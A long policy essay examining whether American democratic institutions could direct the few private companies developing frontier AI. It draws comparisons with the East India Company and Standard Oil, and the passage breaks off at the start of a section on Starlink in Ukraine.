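# Concentration of transformative AI in a few private American companies

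## The claim, the companies and those who could check them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about when anyone will build it, and some doubt that anyone will. In the United States, the organisations closest to building it are companies. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The American ones usually listed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five are private in the sense that the state does not own them, even where the public can buy shares.

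Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, but Altman has since said it will not list in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, lead Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, The Tech Portal reported. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta. Elon Musk runs xAI through SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, which listed its shares in June 2026.

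The companies differ in legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, also describes it as a controlled company, meaning a listed company where one holder or group can elect most of the directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, while a body of independent trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board.

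An American lead in transformative AI would belong first to these companies and the people who control them. Whether American democracy would direct that lead is a separate question, and people thinking about AI policy often assume that it would.

### The argument from democracy

Many people who accept that a race to transformative AI is dangerous still want the United States to run it. They do not deny that haste leaves less time for testing, or that rivals in a hurry cut corners. Their reason is comparative, and it goes roughly like this:

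1. Racing raises the chance of a catastrophe, through accident or misuse.
2. If American developers hold back, China will probably lead instead.
3. A transition that a democracy leads is safer than one that China leads, by a margin large enough to outweigh the danger that racing adds.
4. The United States should therefore race.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, that a democracy's lead would be the safer one. The natural reason to think so is that people who hold power in a democracy must answer to courts, legislatures and voters, who can take that power away. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposal for measuring who holds power over AI, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues make the general point that a democracy's legitimacy depends on institutions that diffuse power and let people take part, with checks and balances to stop any one group from dominating.

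If that is what makes a democratic lead safer, it does so only where those institutions can direct AI. A company's location in San Francisco does not by itself support step three. The democratic case for racing therefore holds only to the extent that American democracy, and not just a set of American companies, directs the technology. If the companies decide alone, people who accepted the danger of a race for democracy's sake face that danger without the benefit they accepted it for.

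"Direct" here means only that a publicly accountable body can learn of an important decision, stop or reverse it, and ensure that the reversal lasts. American institutions could meet this standard in part, or for only some decisions. Legislators need not approve each training run, just as they do not approve each new drug or aircraft. Democracies leave most production to private firms and are no less democratic for it.

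Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in the *Indian Express*, raise a similar worry in response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon. Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Sharma and Monalisa ask who can require a pause, and why the answer should depend mainly on firms that stand to gain by moving first. They argue that voters can remove governments and courts can strike down laws, but frontier developers make many of their most consequential decisions where citizens cannot see them and can hardly influence them. Their opinion piece asserts this lack of influence more than it demonstrates it. Cases in which somebody tried to overrule a powerful company are better evidence.

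Defenders of racing can reply that even an American company that nobody directs works inside an open society, where employees resign and talk to the press, customers leave, and judges hear complaints against the powerful. They may well be right that an executive under those conditions might be a safer custodian of a dangerous technology than a one-party state, but this is a different argument from the one about democracy. It compares a handful of executives with the Chinese Communist Party, so anyone who makes it has to defend the executives on their own record rather than by appealing to the American constitution.

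The claim also does not show that a transition led by China would be better. Weak checks on companies in California do not mean that anyone in Beijing faces stronger ones, and the limited evidence on corporate preparation favours the American companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the marks that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, gave seven developers in the summer of 2025 for their readiness to manage extreme risks. The two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, scored zero. The American companies scored higher, but the best mark was a D, for Anthropic. Those marks are more than a year old, and they cover companies' plans and research, not who can overrule a company. The claim addresses only one justification for the race, though probably the one that most persuades worried people to accept it. It does not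 address other reasons for racing, such as military strength or economic growth.

### How few companies, and how much they hold

Almost no one else can afford to compete. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count after their first-quarter results. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) uses official statistics to put American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of the country's output in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024. That spending covers more than AI, but nearly all of the increase came after the end of 2024.

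Much of this money buys compute, the computing capacity developers need to train and run models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate measures compute in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, and omits some of the world's stock. An earlier Epoch AI summary put the share nearer two-thirds, so the exact level is uncertain, but both the estimate and the summary show it rising. Google is the largest single holder. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, it has about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips Google designed.

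The companies that own AI compute are not always the ones that use it. Epoch AI notes that Google's chips serve its own models, its other products and outside customers who rent capacity, and that Meta does not devote all of its chips to frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented almost all of their compute from the big owners. In September, Epoch AI began estimating how much compute five leading developers use, whoever owns the chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Both ownership and use matter for control, because a developer decides what to train and an owner can in principle refuse to rent.

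Anthropic's accounts give an idea of what staying at the frontier costs. The company reported $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments on 2 November 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and raised the figure to $900.9 billion eight days later, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) and the earlier account in The Tech Portal. About $70.7 billion falls due within a year. Some payments run to 2045, but Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) points out that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments, because the contracts fix no dollar amount. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter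 was $16.96 billion, and at that rate its commitments equal more than thirteen years of revenue.

Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together take 86% of what enterprises spend on large language models through programming interfaces, which let customers build a model into their own software. Anthropic alone takes 55%. Observer, which reports the estimate, notes that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and relied partly on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. The ranking of the two companies therefore deserves more caution than the general picture of concentration.

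### Rivalry and public control

No single firm dominates. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead among developers between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months.

The companies' financing is also less secure than the totals suggest. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which infrastructure spending at the five big owners of compute was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%. If both trends held, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI presents this as a simple extrapolation, which leaves out any revenue the investment may bring. Still, companies that need outside money must keep investors willing to supply it, which somewhat limits what their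 managers can do.

Rivalry of this sort holds prices down and gives customers, including government departments, another supplier to turn to when one makes demands. It also makes it harder for one executive to dictate terms to a state. The 17 changes should reassure anyone who fears that a single company will hold a permanent lead.

They are much less reassuring about public control, because the amount of competition in an industry does not determine how much control the public has over it. An electricity company may have a local monopoly while a public commission sets its prices and can order it to build or repair. Five AI developers may compete fiercely without any public body having the power to make one of them wait. Customers can choose among the models on sale, but that choice does not let them slow the whole industry or avoid a risk that every seller is taking.

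Competition can make restraint harder. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a collective-action problem: a developer that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to its competitors, while the benefit goes to society at large. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. On 9 November, Observer reports, Anthropic released two new versions of Claude, and ten days later its shares were trading. His company's conduct can be read as hypocrisy, but the collective-action account would predict it even if he was sincere, because a company that believes everyone should slow down may still think it useless or ruinous to do so alone. A public authority could bind all the rivals at once, which no competitor can do.

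The rivals also have financial ties to one another. Alphabet and Microsoft both took part in the $26 billion private sale of shares that accompanied Anthropic's listing, and Google and Amazon each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with chips and profits when it grows. These ties do not prove collusion, but they mean that a threat to one developer's revenue also affects the balance sheets of several others, and that companies which compete for customers may jointly oppose a rule that would slow them all.

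Open models weaken private control by spreading the technology beyond a few owners. But nobody can recall a model once copies are in circulation, so an open release leaves the public with about as little control over the model as the company has.

### What a panel of experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked specialists to rate this risk alongside others using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and may revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

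The experts considered 24 risks, each rating only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm as grave as worldwide democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. They did this for two scenarios, one in which companies and governments carried on as they were, and another in which they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

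Power centralisation ranked fourth for expected severity. Under business as usual, the experts gave it an average 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). Under pragmatic mitigation, the average estimate was 11%. When the whole panel named their three greatest concerns among the 24 risks, 23.5% included power centralisation, placing it behind only weapons and cyberattacks.

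The panel gave competition among developers, the racing risk, a 16.6% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, close to the figure for power centralisation. With mitigation, the racing risk fell further, to 7%. Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk which starts higher has further to fall, but these two started almost level. The experts seem to have thought that sensible measures could reduce the danger of a race more easily than they could disperse power once a few actors hold it. One of them called power centralisation stubbornly persistent, arguing that the developers of AI are often also best placed to capture its benefits.

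These percentages are less reliable than their precision suggests. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. Nearly four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America. The category is also broad. It covers any AI-driven concentration of power or resources, whether by a government or a company, as well as unequal benefits. The $100 billion threshold is less than a seventh of what four companies planned to invest in 2026, so an expert could count a purely financial loss as meeting it. The study supports the view that informed people take the concentration of power seriously and doubt that modest measures would remove it, but it can't be used to estimate the probability that American companies will escape democratic control in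 the United States.

The panel was clearer about who should act. It assigned the highest responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues see a danger in relying on both developers and the bodies that oversee them. A developer under competitive pressure has reason to press governments for weaker rules, so both may fail at once instead of making up for each other's weaknesses.

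### The possible checks, and four questions to ask of them

A check is a person or body outside a company's management with the power to stop or reverse the company's decisions. American law and politics provide several checks, some of which can act much more directly than others.

| Check | The power it holds |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | Hires and dismisses the chief executive, and approves the largest transactions |
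| Shareholders | Elect directors, vote on mergers and changes to the charter, and can sue directors who breach their duties |
| Courts | Can forbid or undo a company's action and award damages, once someone with the right to sue brings a case |
| President and executive branch | Award or cancel government contracts, restrict exports and enforce federal law |
| Regulators | Can investigate, demand documents, sue or impose penalties, within the limits of their statutes |
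| Legislators | Write binding rules, fund agencies and summon witnesses |
| Voters | Elect and remove legislators and presidents, but have no vote on a company's decisions |

The bodies closest to a company's decisions are the least accountable to the public. A board can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, but nobody outside the company elects it, and managers often sit on it. At Anthropic, for example, Dario Amodei is a director and Daniela Amodei chairs the board. Voters have the best claim to speak for democracy but are furthest from any particular decision. They must choose representatives, who must pass a law that an agency must enforce and a court may have to uphold.

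Companies can contest that process in several ways. They can seek federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, whether or not Congress replaces them with anything comparable. They can also fund super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Both methods are lawful and can shape the check itself before any particular decision comes up.

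To see whether a check works, it helps to put the same four questions to every attempt to use one.

1. Who could stop the decision?
2. Did they know in time?
3. Did they act?
4. Did their action hold?

The first question is about formal power, whether or not anyone used it, and the third is about the use of that power. Kim and colleagues draw on the same distinction in political theory, between an actor's capacities and its use of them. A regulator that has ample authority but never acts may leave a company as free as a regulator with no authority, but the remedies differ because the inactive regulator lacks will or staff, while the other lacks a statute.

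Nobody can stop a decision they have not heard of, and decisions about AI are hard to follow because much happens before any product appears. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Tom's Hardware calculated from Anthropic's filing that serving customers took less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and that most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. An official who examined only released products would miss most of that computing. Disclosure can also come too late. Once a model has leaked, or a company has signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, there may be nothing an authority can practically undo.

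A body with the knowledge and power to act may still decline to, often for material reasons. A board may fear that staff will leave, a government department may depend on the supplier it is supposed to discipline, and a legislator may fear well-funded opposition. The fourth question covers attempts that seem to succeed at first but don't last. A company can appeal, threaten to withdraw a service, replace the directors who opposed it, or comply on paper while continuing the same conduct.

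Four favourable answers would show that somebody outside management could control the company, but not necessarily that the control would be democratic. That depends on who exercised it. A board or a bloc of founders that reins in a chief executive limits one person's power but gives the public none. A court that enforces a statute, or a legislature whose rule survives a lobbying campaign, comes closer to the democratic control that step three of the argument for racing relies on.

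Any collection of such cases has a bias that favours the sceptic. A company that drops a plan because it expects a regulator to object leaves no dispute to study, so checks that work by anticipation will mostly go unrecorded. Secrecy creates the opposite bias, since a decision that no outsider learned about leaves no case either.

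## The East India Company and Standard Oil

The English East India Company and Standard Oil, the refining group that John D. Rockefeller built, both grew powerful before their governments had worked out how to restrain them. Both governments regained control, but only after long delays. The records of both cases are unusually full. The East India Company kept minutes of thousands of meetings, and the record of the American government's lawsuit against Standard Oil fills 23 printed volumes.

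### A charter, then an army

The East India Company began on 31 December 1600, when Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a charter that gave the Company the sole English right to trade with Asia. The charter needed regular renewal, so the Company's existence depended on the Crown and later on Parliament. Later monarchs expanded its powers. According to Inkstick's *The Company and the State*, the Company gained the power in 1661 to raise ships and soldiers and to make war or peace. By the end of that decade it held Bombay, with sovereignty over the port and island, and from 1677 it could mint its own money.

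Philip Stern (2011) argues in *The Company-State* that the East India Company was a governing body well before its conquests in the 1750s, from which popular histories tend to date its political power. According to Stern, it was already collecting taxes, managing public health and making war. Srivastava, in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, uses the records of 16,740 meetings of managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Srivastava concludes that as the Company grew through wars, it stopped treating its authority as a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament and began to claim it as its own right. On either account, the state had handed over powers of government piecemeal for decades without settling which of them it could take back.

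Parliament investigated corruption in the East India Company in 1695, and in 1698 it used its strongest sanction by giving the monopoly of Asian trade to a rival. The old company survived, and by 1709 the two had merged, so a single company held the monopoly again.

The decisive change came in Bengal, where Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's troops, defeated the province's ruler, the Nawab, at Plassey in June 1757. In August 1765 Clive obtained from the Mughal emperor the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Robins reports in *The Corporation That Changed the World* (2012) that annual collections rose from £606,000 in the year before the Company took over to a peak of £2.5 million two years later.

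News that the Company had become Bengal's tax authority took eight months to reach London. It arrived on 19 April 1766, too late for any minister or director to forbid the change. Clive took advantage of the delay by writing to his agents to buy as much Company stock as they could, and they began buying before other investors in London heard the news that would raise its price.

The Company's directors and shareholders could not control its employees in India either. The shareholders had forbidden them to accept presents from Indian rulers, yet the council that ran Calcutta took £114,000 in gifts when a new Nawab succeeded in February 1765. That August Clive set up the Society of Trade, a private monopoly in salt, betel nut and tobacco that shared its profits among about 60 senior employees. The directors learned of it in 1766 and forbade anyone to take part, but Clive and his colleagues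 did not wind it up until September 1768.

William Dalrymple writes in *The East India Company* (2015) that the Company was answerable only to its shareholders. They could change who ran it, but most of them wanted more money out of Bengal. Each shareholder had one vote, whatever the size of the holding, so in 1763 Clive divided his stock into £500 parcels and created more than 220 artificial voters. Laurence Sulivan, the leading director, who was trying to restrain him, created another 160. Sulivan narrowly won that contest but lost the next one a year later. After news of the *diwani* arrived, the shareholders overrode the directors to raise the dividend from 6% to 10%, and in May 1767 they voted themselves 12.5%.

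Meanwhile, according to Robins, the number of Company soldiers quadrupled during the 1760s, and the number of officers rose tenfold because a commission brought a share of the plunder. By 1770–71, military and commercial spending in Bengal had reached £3.2 million, 50% more than the Company's revenue there. The Hindu's *William Dalrymple on 'The Anarchy'* (2019) quotes Dalrymple calling the Company "dangerously unregulated". Robins writes that the Nawab had been the regulator closest to the Company's conduct, but lost the power to restrain it after Plassey.

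### The famine and the dividend

The monsoon failed in Bengal between August 1769 and January 1770, and the drought destroyed up to half the crops, mostly in the west and north-west. Estimates of deaths from the famine that followed range from 1.2 million (the historian Rajat Datta) to 10 million (Warren Hastings, the Company's governor in Bengal, in 1772). Even the lower figure exceeds London's population at the time.

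The Company did not cause the drought, but it kept collecting taxes during the famine. Earlier rulers of Bengal had customarily responded to famine by banning food exports, controlling prices, waiving taxes and distributing grain. In February 1771 the Company's council in Calcutta told the directors that revenue had risen slightly despite the deaths, and Hastings later admitted that officials had used violence to keep it up. Some employees bought rice early and sold it at famine prices. The Company spent 90,000 rupees on relief, about 0.5 per cent of a year's revenue.

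The first reports of the famine reached London in December 1770, roughly sixteen months after the rains had failed. In March 1771, while the London press was carrying accounts of the famine, the Company's shareholders raised the dividend to 12.5%.

The Seven Years' War had left Britain close to bankruptcy, and William Pitt the Elder, the prime minister, saw Bengal's taxes as a way to fill the Treasury. In 1767 ministers required the East India Company to pay the government £400,000 a year, and Parliament capped the Company's dividend. This legislation was the first to restrain the Company after the conquest, but its purpose was to divide the money, and it did not regulate how the Company governed Bengal.

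Many members of Parliament had also bought shares. Edmund Burke was then a rising politician whose family had speculated heavily, and the fall in the share price in 1769 put his country estate at risk. For some years afterwards he defended Clive and the Company's chartered privileges against Parliament. He later became one of the Company's fiercest critics, so his finances cannot explain his whole career. But a number of legislators stood to lose money from intervention in the years when it might have done the most good. Others objected to intervention on principle. They argued that a charter was a form of property, and that if Parliament could rewrite the Company's charter, it could rewrite anyone's.

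These interests changed when the Company ran out of money. In June 1772 a London banker who had bet against its shares fled his debts, and some 30 banks failed within three weeks. The Company owed more than £1.5 million in bills that its employees had drawn on it, and nearly £1 million in unpaid taxes, which made the Treasury a creditor. By August its directors were privately telling ministers that they needed at least £1 million. Politicians who had lost money on the shares were angry with the directors. Parliament had already set up a committee to investigate the Company that April, after a year of scandalous reports from Bengal, but it was the Company's insolvency that gave ministers the leverage to legislate.

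### What the three Acts changed

| Law | New public power | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating Act, 1773 | A Governor-General and council of five in Calcutta, three of them Parliament's nominees; a Supreme Court in Bengal; a right for ministers to read letters from India; a ban on presents | Its monopoly, its army and the government of Bengal |
| Pitt's India Act, 1784 | A Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors, that could overrule the directors on civil, military and revenue business | Its trade, and most appointments in India |
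| Government of India Act, 1858 | Direct rule by the Crown, which took over the territory and the army | A legal existence until 1874 |

The Regulating Act of 1773 accompanied a £1.4 million government loan to the Company. Lord North, the prime minister, blamed the disorder partly on small shareholders, so the Act doubled the holding needed for a vote to £1,000, which took the vote from 1,246 of the 2,153 shareholders. North hoped that wealthier voters would behave better, but the change made it easier for a few men returning rich from India to take over the Company. The Act also put Parliament's nominees on the council in Calcutta, where they fought the Company's men for control and could not enforce their decisions. In 1780 one of the nominees, Philip Francis, fought a duel with Hastings.

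A more drastic bill, which Burke helped to write, failed in 1783. William Pitt the Younger's India Act followed in 1784 and went further than the 1773 law by letting ministers give the Company orders. The Board, a public body, could now see the Company's political correspondence and overrule its directors before their instructions left London. Shareholders could no longer reverse a decision that the Board had approved.

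That control did not extend reliably to India. The 1784 Act declared schemes of conquest there contrary to the nation's wish and policy, but Company forces still conquered Mysore in 1799, defeated the Marathas by 1818, and took Sind in 1843 and the Sikh Empire in 1849. These wars are mixed evidence of weak control, because ministers approved the governors-general who waged them and often welcomed the results. By then the Company's aims were hard to separate from the British state's.

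Parliament opened trade with India to the Company's competitors in 1813 and ended the Company's commercial business in 1833, but the Company continued to govern an empire and pay dividends. The historian and politician Thomas Macaulay, whom Stern quotes, found it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders should hold such functions. A large rebellion against Company rule broke out in northern India in 1857, and the Crown took over the government of India on 1 November 1858.

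The Dublin Review of Books' *A Licence to Print Money* describes a long-standing view that Parliament eventually curbed the Company's abuses. The dates support this, though it took several decades, during which there was a famine. The result was not necessarily democratic. Few people in Britain could vote in 1784 and nobody in India could, so at best Bengal got a ruler who answered to another country's legislature.

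### Rockefeller's trust

Standard Oil operated in a democracy, and news of its conduct could reach the capital in a day. Its advantage was legal, because individual states chartered American companies while the oil business crossed state lines.

Rockefeller and his partners formed the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U.S.* (1911) sets out the government's allegations that the group had acquired all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries by 1872, and that by 1882 it controlled 90% of the business of producing, shipping, refining and selling oil. Histories often repeat the alleged 90% figure. In explaining their decision, the justices relied on the group's unified control of the industry rather than on a percentage.

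Railway rebates, which were refunds on published rates for favoured customers, helped Standard Oil grow. They let a large refiner ship oil for less than a small one and undersell it. According to the government, the group used this advantage to make competitors join it or close. The rebates were secret. Few outsiders knew, either, how many apparently independent refineries and pipelines belonged to the group until a committee of New York's legislature questioned railway executives in 1879.

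In late 1871 a group of railways and refiners set up the South Improvement Company to divide the oil traffic between them. The scheme caused an outcry, and Pennsylvania suspended the company's charter on 2 April 1872, before it had shipped any oil. But Standard kept the Cleveland refineries it had bought by then.

Standard Oil then took a legal form that was harder for states to regulate. In January 1882 the owners of 40 companies placed their shares with nine trustees, who ran the companies as one business and gave the owners certificates entitling them to part of the combined profits. This was the original "trust", from which antitrust law takes its name. The trust had no state charter, though each company still had one from its own state.

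Congress responded with the Sherman Act of 2 July 1890. Section 1 outlawed any contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade among the states, and section 2 made it a crime to monopolise any part of that trade. The maximum penalty was a $5,000 fine and a year in prison, but the Act also let the government ask a court to break up an illegal combination.

Ohio acted first, under its own law. On 2 March 1892 its supreme court ruled that Standard Oil of Ohio had no right to take part in the trust and declared the agreement void. The trustees announced that they would dissolve the trust. They controlled 84 companies and transferred their shares in 64 of them to the other 20, which the same people continued to own. The federal government later called the procedure a sham. Ohio's attorney general began contempt proceedings in 1897.

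The group then moved its legal home to New Jersey, which allowed a company to own shares in other companies wherever they operated. In January 1899 the directors of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey widened its charter to cover almost any kind of business and raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million. Owners of the various Standard companies exchanged their shares for shares in this one. The arrangement that Ohio had declared unlawful now existed in a form that New Jersey permitted, under much the same management. Ohio's judges had known the facts when they ruled against the arrangement, but their ruling hardly affected the business.

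### The federal case

The Sherman Act gave the federal government a power that Ohio lacked, but the government did not use it against Standard Oil for sixteen years. The courts were partly responsible. In 1895, in a case about sugar refining, the Supreme Court treated manufacturing as separate from interstate commerce and therefore largely beyond the Act. It moved away from that view in later cases, notably when it broke up a railway combination in 1904. Standard's lawyers still relied on the 1895 decision in 1911, and the justices answered that the Court had already rejected their reading of it.

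Public opinion of Standard Oil also changed. The journalist Ida Tarbell published a history of the company in nineteen parts in *McClure's Magazine* and then as a book in 1904. Her history gave readers a connected account of rebates, secret ownership and ruined competitors. Many people have credited it with hastening the break-up, which is plausible, although Theodore Roosevelt's administration had its own political reasons to take on the trusts. The government sued on 15 November 1906.

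The government said Standard Oil had deliberately excluded competitors for decades through rebates, local price-cutting, spying and companies that only pretended to be independent. Standard's lawyers replied that the company had grown through skill and lawful competition, increased production, and sold oil to consumers for far less than they would otherwise have paid. They argued that any wrongdoing was either exceptional or common practice at the time.

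Four federal judges ruled for the government in *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* (1909), and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld them in May 1911. Chief Justice Edward White reasoned that bringing so many companies under one owner in 1899 raised a presumption that the purpose was to exclude others, and that the group's conduct before and after confirmed it. He counted the group's slow response to Ohio's ruling, a manoeuvre that had defeated the state, as part of that evidence. He did not try to settle every charge in what he called a "jungle of conflicting testimony".

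The New Jersey company had to give the shares of its subsidiaries back to its own shareholders, and the judges forbade everyone involved from recreating the combination by other means. The Court softened the order by extending the time for compliance from thirty days to at least six months. It also struck out a clause that would have barred the companies from trading oil across state lines until they had separated, because a stoppage might seriously injure the public. The country's need for the company's oil limited how harshly a court could treat the company.

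The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)* describes the decision to dissolve the company as unanimous, but Justice John Marshall Harlan objected to part of the reasoning. The Court had read the Sherman Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints of trade, a limit that Congress had repeatedly declined to add. Samuel Dodd, the Standard lawyer who had designed the trust, had argued for the same reading. Although the company lost, the ruling made the law more lenient toward big business.

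The dissolution lasted, and the separate companies gradually became competitors. At first, though, Rockefeller and Standard's other shareholders owned shares in all of them. Standard's share of refining had already fallen to roughly two-thirds by 1911, as new firms grew by refining oil from Texas and elsewhere. Those firms deserve some of the credit that people usually give the Court for reducing Standard's dominance.

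### How long control took

Reasonable people could disagree about when the British state became able to overrule the East India Company with lasting effect, so the table gives two dates for effective control.

| Company | Dominant by | First law | Effective control | Years from first law | Years from dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, policy made in London | 1765 | 1773 | 1784 | 11 | 19 |
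| East India Company, rule in India | 1765 | 1773 | 1858 | 85 | 93 |
| Standard Oil | 1882 | 1890 | 1911 | 21 | 29 |

Counting from the 1767 cap on dividends would add six years to each of the East India Company's figures in the fifth column. Standard Oil's date of dominance is based on the government's account. Changing either choice would still leave the quickest success more than a decade after legislators first acted.

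Distance was the biggest obstacle to controlling the East India Company in its early years, when nobody in London could have stopped the *diwani* or relieved the famine in time, whatever their motives. It explains less after 1770, when ministers knew roughly what had happened. From then on, the people with power over the Company had reasons to leave it alone, because the Treasury received £400,000 a year from it and politicians owned its shares. Government control increased soon after those reasons weakened.

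Standard Oil's delay had other causes. The federal government did not depend on the company's profits, and distance was no obstacle. The company's move to New Jersey defeated Ohio's efforts against it, but does not explain the whole delay of nearly 21 years between the Sherman Act and the final judgment, because the Act applied in New Jersey too. The federal government took more than 16 of those years to sue, and the litigation took another four and a half. Most of the delay therefore came from the government not using the law, which a precedent discouraged it from doing at first. Legislators' interests may also have contributed. In 1908 a newspaper owner published letters showing that Standard had paid Joseph Foraker, a senator from Ohio, while he was in office. It is hard to say how much such payments delayed action against the company.

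### How far the analogy holds

Unlike the East India Company, AI companies have no armies and rule no territory. They cannot tax a population, make war, or resist a court order by force. This is a large difference, and comparisons that ignore it deserve suspicion. Dalrymple, writing in 2015 about corporations in general, argued that the strongest modern companies do not need armies because they can rely on governments to protect their interests and bail them out. But a company that relies on a government for protection is weaker than that government, so the difficulty is whether officials want to use their power.

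The Treasury's share of Bengal's revenue is a better guide than the East India Company's regiments to whether Washington would restrain AI companies. Spending on computers and data centres has become a noticeable part of the American economy, so a president who ordered a long pause would have to answer for the slowdown, even though the government takes no special payment from AI companies. The companies also lobby over AI law and spend money on elections, as the East India Company's shareholders used seats in Parliament in the eighteenth century, though their lobbying leaves more of a public record than Clive's purchases of seats did.

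The British state had one form of leverage over the East India Company that the American government lacks over frontier AI developers. The Company needed Parliament to renew its charter every few decades, and Parliament could set conditions each time. A frontier developer's corporate charter does not expire, and the developer needs no federal licence to train a model. Standard Oil is a closer comparison on this point, since it too held an ordinary charter and was subject to general laws.

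Standard Oil's history is also relevant to the choice between state and federal rules. Ohio's experience supports the view that a single state cannot control a national business, since a company can change its state of incorporation far more easily than it can move its pipelines or data centres. But the federal government did not sue Standard under the Sherman Act until sixteen years after the Act passed, which supports the concern that a federal law might displace state action and then go unenforced. If a federal statute preempted state AI laws and enforcement was similarly delayed, states could not use their own laws to act in the meantime.

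Standard Oil's secrecy is more relevant to AI developers than the East India Company's distance from London. News from a laboratory in California can reach Washington immediately, if somebody sends it. Standard Oil's railway rebates were secret even though the railways ran near the legislators, and a developer's internal use of its models is hidden in much the same way. Disclosure rules can remedy this secrecy more easily than anyone could have shortened the voyage from Calcutta.

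The strongest ground for optimism is that governments eventually brought both companies under control without a revolution in Britain or the United States. Elected governments in America could draw on persistent critics, independent courts and journalists, and Parliament could use the East India Company's debts as leverage. Modern regulators have larger staffs and wider powers than Lord North or the Ohio attorney general had. Two companies are also too few to show how long control normally takes, especially when both are famous because it came late. Few people remember the South Improvement Company, which Pennsylvania dealt with in a few months.

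Still, a company can do lasting harm before a government brings it under control. The Court could return Standard Oil's shares to their owners, but it could not revive the competitors that had lost their businesses. Parliament passed the Regulating Act three years after the worst of the famine. If an American law on frontier AI passed in 2026 took as long to bring a developer under control as the Sherman Act took with Standard Oil, it would succeed in 2047. If AI advances as fast as forecasters of transformative AI expect, many of the decisions the law was meant to govern would already have been made.

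## Starlink in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has depended on SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, since the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who controls most of SpaceX's shareholder votes, refused to extend Starlink to Crimea for a planned Ukrainian attack. Reuters reported that around the end of that month he ordered engineers to cut off the service during a Ukrainian advance, an account that SpaceX calls inaccurate. In October 2026 a speed limit on the network hampered Ukraine's air defences, and by early December nobody had publicly established who ordered it.

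### From donation to military network

Starlink provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit, which connect to terminals about the size of a pizza box. On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion began, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Musk on Twitter for terminals. Musk replied ten hours later that the service was active in Ukraine. SpaceX had already talked with the American government about providing it, according to a Reuters investigation that Insurance Journal (2025) reprinted.

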